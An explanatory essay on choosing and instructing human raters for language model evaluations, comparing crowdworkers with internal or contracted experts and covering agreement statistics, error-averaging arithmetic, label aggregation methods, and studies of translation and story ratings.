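# Crowdworkers or internal experts as raters of language model answers, and whether to tell them the answers come from AI

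## Who rates model answers and what they can be told

In a human evaluation of a language model, people called raters read the model's answers and judge them. Automatic measures exist, but researchers still rely on human judgement to assess qualities such as tact, safety and sound medical advice, and to check the automatic measures. Anyone who sets up such an evaluation has to choose the raters and decide what to tell them about the answers.

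A team that has built a chatbot might want to know how well it replies to people in distress, and have a few hundred of its replies to messages about panic, self-harm or a violent partner. The team could hire 200 crowdworkers, who do short tasks for pay on an online platform and usually have no training in the subject, or ask five clinicians who already work for the company. The crowdworkers would supply many opinions on every reply. The clinicians would know what a suicide risk assessment should contain, but they would be judging their own employer's product. The team also has to decide whether to tell either group that a machine wrote the replies.

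OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project supported by more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies and some rated the safety of ChatGPT's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI calls these reviewers independent, so they were experts but not its own staff.

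Distress is one example of a sensitive topic, meaning a subject on which a bad answer can do serious harm or on which values divide people. OpenAI's project covered topics of the first kind, including psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research collection of safety ratings, covers more of the second kind. About 22% of its 350 conversations concern race and 14% politics, compared with 7% on medical matters. The kind of topic affects who counts as an expert. A psychiatrist is probably qualified to judge whether a reply handles psychosis safely, but it is much less clear who is qualified to judge a political joke.

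Sensitive conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Evaluators therefore select hard cases, so the failure rates they find do not apply to ordinary use.

### Rating formats and their uses

Most teams ask raters for a score. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 56% of studies used Likert scales, which run from, for example, "not at all" to "very much". The wording of the question matters a great deal. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts scored supportive conversations on questions such as "To what extent did the supporter dismiss their partner's emotions?" They agreed fairly well on whether a supporter had given unsolicited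 advice, which is visible in the text, and less well on whether the supporter had shown understanding. Readers often cannot check the wording, because many papers don't report it. A review of 165 papers, summarised by Gehrmann and colleagues, found that the exact question was missing for 311 of 478 quality judgements.

Scores tend to cluster at the top of the scale, which makes it hard to distinguish several competent models that all earn 4 or 5 out of 5. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models in online counselling, discusses this ceiling effect and the case for adding rankings. Scores also depend on what else the rater has read. *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a study in which therapists and lay people judged short counselling replies from GPT-2, GPT-3 and human therapists. Raters found the same human replies less coherent when they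 appeared with GPT-3's replies than with GPT-2's weaker ones. The lay raters' scores shifted more than the therapists' did.

A label is coarser, such as safe or unsafe, or present or absent. The crowd raters in DICES answered No, Yes or Unsure to 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single Yes made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In *What Users Cannot See*, a study of emotional support, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) combined a label with a score. Raters first marked whether a behaviour occurred, such as agreeing with the user's view of who was to blame, then scored its strength from 1 to 4. This distinguishes a rater who missed the behaviour from one who noticed it and thought it mild.

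Raters can also choose between two answers to the same message. Reviewers in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had five options, from A clearly better, through a tie, to B clearly better. Comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores obscure. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes problems with comparison in a study of model judges (language models used in place of human raters). The judges can favour longer answers or those in a certain position, and their choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

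Comparing answers can be less work than scoring them one at a time, depending on how many there are. Data workers who rated health chatbots for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found comparisons quicker and easier. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, raters took 61 minutes on average with paired comparisons and 26 with scores, probably because the eight texts made 28 pairs. The ranking of the models also differed between formats. GPT-4 came first every time, but the German model Luminous-Base beat Llama 2 in paired comparisons and lost to it on scores. Each format had a different group of only five raters, so the swap may be due as much to the raters as to the format.

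A rubric turns the judgement into a checklist. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each item states a criterion worth positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Whoever writes the rubric then supplies much of the expertise. An untrained rater can see whether a reply gives the number of a crisis line, but will find it harder to judge whether the reply asked enough about a plan to self-harm.

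How much a flaw in the raters matters depends on how the ratings are used. If a team is only comparing two systems, a rater who is equally lenient towards both does little damage. A release decision depends on the absolute level of the ratings, so leniency biases it directly. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. When ratings are used for training, the model learns whatever the raters reward, including their mistakes. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for the chip company NVIDIA partly on labels from in-house annotators (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*).

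Human ratings can also be used to calibrate a model judge, which then rates the remaining answers. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 simulated conversations, many of them about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The team checked a GPT-4o judge against those ratings and had it score 125 model configurations, so the six clinicians' rating habits can affect every score on the leaderboard.

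### Expertise and employment

Replacing the 200 crowdworkers with the five staff clinicians means that the raters have clinical training and also work for the company whose chatbot they are judging. If the two groups give different ratings, the ratings alone can't show which change was responsible.

A domain expert is a person with professional training in the subject of the answer, such as a psychiatrist or a translator. Contracted experts are domain experts whom the developer hires from outside, directly or through a staffing company. Internal experts are domain experts who work for the organisation whose model is being tested or belong to the research team. Research team members count as internal because people who design a study usually hope for a particular result. Some employees who rate answers are not experts in the subject.

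| Rater | Training in the subject | Tie to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | Usually none | Pay for a short task |
| Contracted expert | Professional | Pay under an outside contract |
| Internal expert | Professional | Employment, or a place on the research team |
| Other in-house annotator | Not necessarily | Employment |

Training in a company's rules makes annotators expert in its policy, but not in a subject such as suicide prevention. For example, annotators for *AEGIS* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA safety project, attended group training about every two weeks, and the project leads regularly re-checked at least 15% of the work against the guidelines.

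Working for the company that makes the model could make raters more lenient or more critical. Staff may want the product to do well, or be so used to the company's idea of a good answer that they no longer notice its faults. They may also have seen the model fail so often that they judge it more harshly than outsiders would. Both explanations are guesses until someone tests them, and the obvious test is to give clinicians employed by the company and comparable outside clinicians the same replies and instructions. Most studies instead compare crowdworkers with outside experts, so they provide evidence about the effect of training but not of employment.

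The disagreement between experts and crowdworkers in DICES could come from crowd error or from a difference in standards. Google's in-house trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as a crowd of 104 people, and the expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of conversations only the experts saw something unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. With so many raters behind each majority, random slips cannot explain a gap that size. The crowd may have made a shared error, a mistake that all raters of one kind tend to make in the same direction and that averaging cannot remove. But the experts were also Google employees who define the company's rater guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter company standard.

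Good reporting describes raters' expertise separately from their independence from the authors. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), on software that writes literature reviews, had three expert evaluators. The paper gives their research background and cautions that "expert" does not mean a specialist in every topic. It separately states that none of them was an author, a member of the authors' laboratory or part of a collaborating team.

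### How far raters agree

Researchers usually check whether raters agree before they rely on the ratings. Suppose two of the clinicians each label 100 of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A says unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They give the same label to 85 replies, so raw agreement is 85%. But both say "safe" most of the time, and two people who do that will often coincide without reading a word. If A picked "safe" at random 90% of the time and B 85% of the time, both would say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of replies and both "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

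kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If the pair had agreed that 45 replies were safe and 40 were unsafe, and disagreed on the same 15, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70.

When one label dominates, kappa becomes unstable. If both raters say "safe" on 96 replies and each flags two that the other passes, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is just below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, uses the usual name for this, the kappa paradox. Safety labels are often lopsided, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. A low kappa can still reflect a real problem. In the table above, the clinicians flagged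 20 replies between them but agreed on only 5 of those. That should worry a team that wants to find dangerous replies, even though raw agreement is 85%.

Raw agreement percentages are hard to interpret on their own for the same reason. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. At 74%, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician rejected half the replies and about 0.19 if each rejected a fifth. The clinicians in K-Bench agreed on 98.2% of items about sound clinical judgement, but the models on its leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 on those items, so agreement was probably easy because nearly every answer passed. The same clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was.

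Other statistics measure agreement for other kinds of rating. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing ratings and different types of scale. Alpha is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it is negative for systematic disagreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise.

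No fixed value of any of these measures separates good ratings from bad. Kumar and colleagues call the usual bands ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") arbitrary and instead use the agreement experts reach on the same question as the benchmark. That comparison is fair only if both figures measure agreement with the same kind of reference. Vowels and colleagues report that their model judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%, and they present the judge as more consistent. But a consensus smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than a single clinician's ratings. Chi and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison of model judges with averaged expert ratings.

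Raters can also agree and be wrong. Suppose a reply warmly assures a frightened man that his neighbours probably are watching him. Even if 200 crowdworkers all found it supportive, a psychiatrist would still call it harmful. Low agreement doesn't always come from careless work either. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that it can mean the text, or the quality being rated, is more complicated than the scale allows. Raters who disagree may also know too little about what they are rating. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, and alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32. The paper does not treat crowdworkers as ground truth on how an assistant behaves, and suggests that they may have had limited knowledge or too little time per task.

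### What to tell raters about authorship

Suppose the team adds replies from human counsellors for comparison. It could tell raters truthfully whether a person or an AI wrote each reply, which would put them in a position similar to that of someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot. But if the replies marked "AI" score lower, the cause may be the writing or the source label, because every reply written by the AI also carries the "AI" label.

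Researchers can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text by giving raters a false source. One group sees a reply labelled "written by a counsellor" and another sees the same reply labelled "written by AI", so at least one group is misled. Because the text is the same, any difference in the average rating is the label effect. If the reply averages 4.1 with the counsellor label and 3.7 with the AI label, the label effect of "AI" is −0.4.

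The team could instead drop the human replies and tell raters that everything they read comes from AI. Popp and colleagues did this, with a box on every evaluation page stating that language models had generated the texts. Or the team could keep both human and AI replies and tell raters that the set is mixed, without saying which is which. Raters then know that some replies come from AI and may start trying to spot them.

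Finally, the team could tell raters nothing about who wrote the answers. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study did not learn that a language model had written the replies until the debriefing, when researchers explain after a study what they withheld and why. Raters who are told nothing still form beliefs about the source, and those beliefs can differ between raters without the researchers knowing. Research rules on consent also apply to both silence and false labels.

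Blinding raters means hiding which source or system produced each answer, and it is a separate decision from whether to tell them that answers come from AI. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three raters with psychiatric training judged answers from nine models and one human without knowing the source of each. Researchers who blind raters this way can still tell them that the set mixes human and AI answers, or tell them nothing about the sources. A team comparing two chatbots can tell raters that every answer comes from AI and still hide which chatbot wrote each one.

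The choice of raters narrows these options. Crowdworkers may not know who commissioned the task. The five clinicians on staff know what their employer makes, so if a colleague sends them a batch of replies to people in distress, they will assume the chatbot wrote at least some of them.

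## When many cheap ratings beat a few expert ones

The choice between 200 crowdworkers and five clinicians depends on two kinds of error, and averaging reduces only one of them. Suppose each of the chatbot's replies has a true score, the one a perfect judge would give. A rater can miss it for individual reasons, such as being tired, generous by temperament or careless with the question. A rater can also miss it because of a shared error. For example, crowdworkers may all overrate a warm reply because none of them knows what a suicide risk assessment should contain. If the individual misses are independent of one another, then for the average of n ratings

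expected squared error = (shared error)² + (individual variance) / n

The individual variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far single ratings scatter around the average for that kind of rater. Its effect shrinks as n grows because ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low. A shared error shifts every rating in the same direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't reduce it.

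The organisers of an evaluation can cause raters to make the same error. Mind Matters (2020) describes an experiment in which the economist Jack Treynor asked students to guess the number of beans in a jar. Their guesses averaged 871. Treynor then advised them to allow for the air space at the top and the thin plastic walls, and the average rose to 979, about 15% too high. Rating guidelines also go to every rater, so a misleading line in them can shift the average rating.

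### A worked example

In an invented example, crowdworkers charge $1 per rating and have a shared error of 0.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.0. Experts charge $15 and have a shared error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7. For $30 per answer, the team can buy 30 crowd ratings, with an expected squared error of 0.16 + 1/30 = 0.193, or two expert ratings, with 0.01 + 0.49/2 = 0.255, so the crowd ratings are more accurate. For $60, it can buy 60 crowd ratings, with an expected squared error of 0.16 + 1/60 = 0.177, or four expert ratings, with 0.01 + 0.49/4 = 0.133, so the expert ratings are more accurate.

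| Spending per answer | Crowd, shared error 0.4 | Crowd, shared error 0.2 | Experts, shared error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.193 | 0.073 | 0.255 |
| $60 | 0.177 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| $240 | 0.164 | 0.044 | 0.041 |

The two lines cross at a budget B of about $42, where 0.16 + 1/B equals 0.01 + 7.35/B. The 7.35 is the experts' variance of 0.49 times their price of $15. Four experts have a lower error than any number of these crowdworkers, whose error can never fall below 0.16.

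If the crowd's shared error is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the crossing point moves from $42 to about $212. Halving the experts' price would only move it to about $18. So the decision depends heavily on the crowd's shared error, which is also the hardest number to get, because it can't be measured from how much the crowd agrees. Experiments that compare crowds with experts give some idea of its size for particular kinds of text.

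Real crowd ratings can cost far less than $1. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers checked explanations of what single neurons in a neural network respond to, and 15 ratings cost $0.06. At that price, a team can collect enough ratings to average out almost all of the error specific to individual raters, leaving mostly the error they share.

The formula overstates the accuracy of large crowds if individual raters' errors are correlated. Crowdworkers may overrate one reply together and underrate the next together, and a constant shared error of 0.4 does not capture this. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, gives the effective number of raters as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between two raters' errors. If γ is 0.1, a thousand raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the example, 30 crowdworkers would be equivalent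 to fewer than eight, and their error at $30 would rise to 0.290. The two experts would then have a smaller error, 0.280, even if their own errors were just as correlated.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derive a more general version of the formula, with unequal weights and correlated judgements, and find that even a biased crowd's average almost always beats the judgement of a member picked at random. They also find that the most useful person to add is one whose errors differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is somewhat less skilled.

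### More raters or more replies

Most teams want an average over many replies, so they also have to decide whether to spend money on more raters per reply or on more replies. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports using more replies when the aim is to rank systems. Rankings were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

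*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest number of ratings needed to tell two simulated models apart. The researchers resampled real ratings, including those in the DICES dataset, to simulate one model that answered like the human raters and another with 30% of its responses scrambled. When they compared the full spread of safety ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 100 people rating each conversation. When they compared only the most common label, they needed 5,000, with 40 people per conversation. But on a set of social media comments, one rating per comment was best for comparing the most common label. The usual three to five ratings per item may therefore be too few for a team that cares how raters' opinions are split, and more than necessary for one that only wants a ranking.

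Pandita and colleagues also show that an analysis can overstate a result if it ignores that the same people rate many items. In one DICES comparison, ignoring this gave a p-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045. This matters for small expert panels because if one of the five clinicians is lenient, that leniency affects every reply the clinician rates, and adding another hundred replies doesn't average it out.

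### When a shared error cancels

If a shared error affects both systems equally, it cancels when they are compared, and only individual variance matters. In the invented example, crowdworkers then give more than seven times as much precision per dollar as experts, so they are the better choice for such a comparison at every budget.

But crowdworkers can rank two chatbots wrongly if they overrate only long, warm replies and the weaker chatbot writes them. Suppose the chatbots deserve average ratings of 3.6 and 3.3, and crowdworkers overrate the weaker one by 0.4 for its style. It then scores 3.7, above the better one's 3.6. Hiring 2,000 crowdworkers instead of 200 would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. A crowd is fairly safe for comparing two versions of the same model with similar styles, but not for comparing a terse chatbot with an effusive one, at least until someone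 has checked how the crowd responds to style.

### Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method

Labels such as safe and unsafe have no natural average, so teams often take a majority vote. If each rater is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote of five raters is right 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right about 98% of the time. But if a reply gently encourages a dangerous plan and only 40% of crowdworkers would notice, a majority vote of five would flag the reply 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15%. *Odds Law* shows more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which an individual voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

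Majority voting also counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true answers, and applied the method to patient records. For safety ratings, the method starts with a provisional label for each reply, such as the majority's. It compares each rater's labels with the provisional ones to estimate how often that rater flags unsafe replies and how often they flag safe ones. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is unsafe, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

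This can overturn a majority, as an invented example shows. Half of all replies are unsafe. Rater A flags 90% of the unsafe replies and 10% of the safe ones, while B and C each flag 60% of the unsafe replies and 40% of the safe ones. On one reply, A flags it and B and C pass it. The probability of those three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the reply is unsafe and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. The probability that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although the majority called it safe.

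Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting when raters differ in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them hostile. With five labels per item, majority voting was right 87.3% of the time and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. Without the hostile annotators, Dawid-Skene's advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

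Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a key assumption. If most crowdworkers miss the same dangerous replies, the provisional labels for those replies are wrong. The one person who spots the danger then repeatedly disagrees with the labels, and the method treats that person as unreliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods with this assumption can keep getting a constant share of labels wrong even with an unlimited number of raters who are each better than chance. The paper's alternative also models which raters tend to vote together, and it did better on three real datasets. But it still uses only the votes, so it can't detect a mistake that every rater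 makes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Together the models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Kohli's figure for human annotators is 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. But the task was short logical judgements, and untrained people may well share more blind spots when they rate clinical advice.

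### Buying both kinds of rating

A team can detect an error that crowdworkers share by paying experts to rate some of the same replies. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how many. The team collects a cheap rating for every reply and an expensive one for a random subset, then uses the average difference between the two on that subset to correct the cheap average. This removes the crowd's shared error relative to the experts, but not any error the experts share.

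Cheap ratings help more the closer they are to the expert ratings. If a cheap rating costs $1 and an expert rating costs $15, cheap ratings are worth buying only if their mean squared difference from the expert ratings is below 15/16 of the variance of the expert ratings. If that difference is half the variance, the best plan is for experts to rate about 26% of the replies, which costs about 21% less than getting the same precision from expert ratings alone. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, a related method that sends the hardest cases to the expensive rater needed about 40% of the usual budget. Both raters in that test were language models, so the saving may be smaller with crowdworkers and clinicians, who probably disagree more.

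### What the ratings should measure

A rating's error is its distance from a target, which so far has been whether the reply is sound. Expert judgment is the best available approximation of a reply's correctness and safety, though experts also disagree, for example about how severe a suicide risk is.

The team may instead want to know whether frightened people would understand a reply or accept its advice. Clinicians are used to clinical language and may all overrate how clear it is, in which case they have the larger shared error. If the two shared errors in the worked example are swapped, the crowd's ratings are more accurate at every budget. But the raters need to resemble people in distress, and two hundred crowdworkers are not a representative sample of them. Recruiting more crowdworkers would not fix that.

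Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users have to agree with a model's decisions, the people who judge it should be drawn from its users. They warn against using detailed rules to force raters to agree, and cite a study of violence on television. Its raters agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would have done.

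For a sensitive topic, the team will often need ratings from both clinicians and users. A reply can contain a correct safety plan that nobody in a panic would read to the end, and a reply that users love can be dangerous. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide both problems.

### Disagreement as information

Everything above treats differences between raters as noise around one true score. Many researchers reject that for subjective questions. Pandita and colleagues write that collapsing several ratings into one label erases disagreement that may reflect real differences of view, especially on toxicity and hate speech. According to Kraus and Kroll, if raters differ on how often a name occurs in a document, someone has miscounted, but raters who differ on whether a remark is sexist may be drawing on different experience and beliefs. In the second case the researcher should keep the spread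 of answers, though some of it will still come from carelessness.

An overall agreement statistic does not show which items raters disagree on. In the datasets that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items, whichever criterion they were judging.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied whether disagreement comes from the raters, the items or the task format. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 conversations, each with two model responses, first by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and separately by choosing the better response and saying by how much. Each item had the same two raters in both formats. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, but the students mostly disagreed about different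 items. Only about a quarter of the strongly disputed items in one format were also strongly disputed in the other, and the correlation between the two sets of disagreements was 0.2.

To test the effect of the raters, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students with small language models and found that the items each group disputed overlapped by less than 7%. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves. That may be too strong, because with two raters per item, one careless answer can make an item look disputed, and random slips alone would keep the overlap low. The study also can't show whether crowdworkers and experts dispute the same items, because it compared students only with models.

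Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found much more overlap. Three doctoral students (who wrote the paper), 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models applied the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Texts that divided the students tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models too. The two results are compatible if a text's ambiguity depends on the question asked about it. Nakamura and colleagues kept the question fixed, while Dsouza and Kovatchev changed it and deliberately left "quality" undefined. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. It probably helped that the students had seen the texts before and developed the new rules, but most of the recent models also agreed more with the students after the change. A team whose raters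 disagree should probably review its question before paying for more raters.

A company can keep raters' disagreement and still make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a chatbot. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters meant to stop a workplace assistant from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people, selected to resemble the assistant's users, whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but answers leaned towards yes for most questions, and they chose the stricter filter. However, they had not asked the participants whether the assistant should refuse to answer.

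Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting ambiguous items both ways, so that the decision takes disagreement into account. Suppose the clinicians agree that 10 of 100 replies are unsafe and could defend either label for another 8. The unsafe rate is then between 10% and 18%. If the company's limit is 20%, it can release the chatbot without settling those eight. If the limit is 15%, someone has to rule on them, and more expert time would be most useful there.

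## Experiments on writing and translation

In the worked example, the better choice of rater depended mostly on how large the crowd's shared error was. Early experiments suggested that this error was small when the labels were simple. In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to repeat five labelling tasks that experts had already done, such as judging whether one sentence followed from another and scoring newspaper headlines for emotions like fear and joy. On the headlines, the average of about four crowdworkers matched a single expert.

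Ordinary readers know whether a headline is frightening, so the crowdworkers probably made few of the same mistakes. Translation looked similar for a while. Chris Callison-Burch reported in 2009 that Mechanical Turk workers could agree with experts about translation quality, as Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) note in *A Needle in a Haystack*. Machine translations were often garbled then, and readers could reject the garbled ones without special training.

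### Translation

The results changed as machine translation improved. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, ranks competing systems by human ratings. In 2019, its raters scored machine translations of news as equal to human ones from German to English and from English to Russian, and as better than human ones from English to German. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) examined who those raters were. Crowdworkers supplied 487,674 judgements, fewer than half of them from workers who passed quality control. The other 242,424, a third of the total, came from machine translation researchers, who knew the technology but were not necessarily trained translators.

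Toral had eight translators and six bilingual non-translators compare human and machine versions of about 300 sentences in each translation direction. The two groups differed most from German to English. The two translators who rated that direction preferred one of the human translations to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, with ties making up the rest. The only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%. From English to German, the non-translators slightly favoured the machine and the translators slightly favoured the human, but neither preference was statistically significant. These results therefore didn't support the claim that the machine was better than people, but they were consistent with the claim that it was equal.

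Both groups preferred the human translation from English to Russian. Training can't explain why this result differed from the one in 2019, because the non-translators also preferred the human translation. Toral also gave raters more of the surrounding text and showed them both versions at once. Either change could have exposed errors that the original raters missed.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the raters better in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. At Google, they had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from the 2020 competition on the same 0-to-6 scale. The English-to-German set had 1,418 segments, mostly single sentences, each with three human and seven machine translations. Each translated segment got one rating from a pool of 276 crowdworkers and three from a pool of six professionals.

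| English to German | Crowd | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Crowdworkers scored the best human translation 0.15 points higher than the professionals did, and the best machine translation 1.16 points higher. Their ratings would therefore favor the machines in a comparison with human translators. They also ranked the paraphrased translation, whose author had deliberately used unusual wording, below two of the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

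But the crowd ranked the seven English-to-German machines almost as the professionals did, swapping only second and third place. It did worse from Chinese to English, where it put a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals put both human translations at the top. It also ordered the leading machines differently from the professionals, though the professionals separated the best six by only 0.06 points.

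Having translators among the raters didn't guarantee a good result. WMT's official 2020 ratings of English-to-German translations came from researchers and translators, who ranked the paraphrased translation last of ten. The cause may have been the method rather than the people, since WMT collected fewer than one usable rating for every two segments and used a different scale. Freitag and colleagues also mention that WMT's ratings came from the competition's own participants until 2016. Those raters may have had an interest in the outcome, much as a developer's staff do, but the study doesn't measure the effect.

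Six other professionals marked individual errors in the translations and labelled each as major or minor. In English-to-German, machine translations lost about four times as many points as human translations for mistranslated words and phrases, but only about twice as many for grammar. A fluent mistranslation looks fine to anyone who doesn't compare it closely with the original. Many automatic metrics matched this error count better than WMT's human ratings did. In 2021 WMT's competition for automatic metrics adopted professional error marking as its standard.

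### Stories

Story raters have no source text to check against, as translation raters do, so they have to rely on their own sense of what is good. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, took 200 story prompts from Reddit. For each prompt, they used one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, both cut to at most 150 words. Three crowdworkers who lived in English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Three English teachers scored the same stories.

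GPT-2 often wandered away from the prompt, so relevance should have been easy to judge:

| Average relevance score | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| Teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

The first row gives a range because Karpinska and colleagues repeated the human-story task on three days with new workers each time. On the third day, the crowd rated human stories as barely more relevant than GPT-2's. Workers who saw both stories together found most of the difference that the teachers did.

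The teachers had a basis for comparison too. They rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the two sets. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Some of the teachers' advantage therefore came from practice and comparison rather than training. A team can give crowdworkers a comparison cheaply, since Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.35 per pair of stories and $0.20 per single story.

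Expertise helped with only some qualities. The teachers agreed moderately on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54), but not on likability (−0.07) or grammar (0.00). Two of them met to discuss 60 of their worst disagreements and settled about 80%. In about 20% of cases, one of them had changed their rating before the discussion because the first had been a lapse.

The experts also cost only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as the crowd, compared with 15 times in the invented example. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from the crowd and $187.50 from the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally. Three teachers from the freelance site Upwork cost $262.50 and gave similar results. With prices this close, there is little reason to use a crowd unless the team wants the views of ordinary readers, though experts such as psychiatrists would charge far more than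 English teachers.

### Screening crowdworkers

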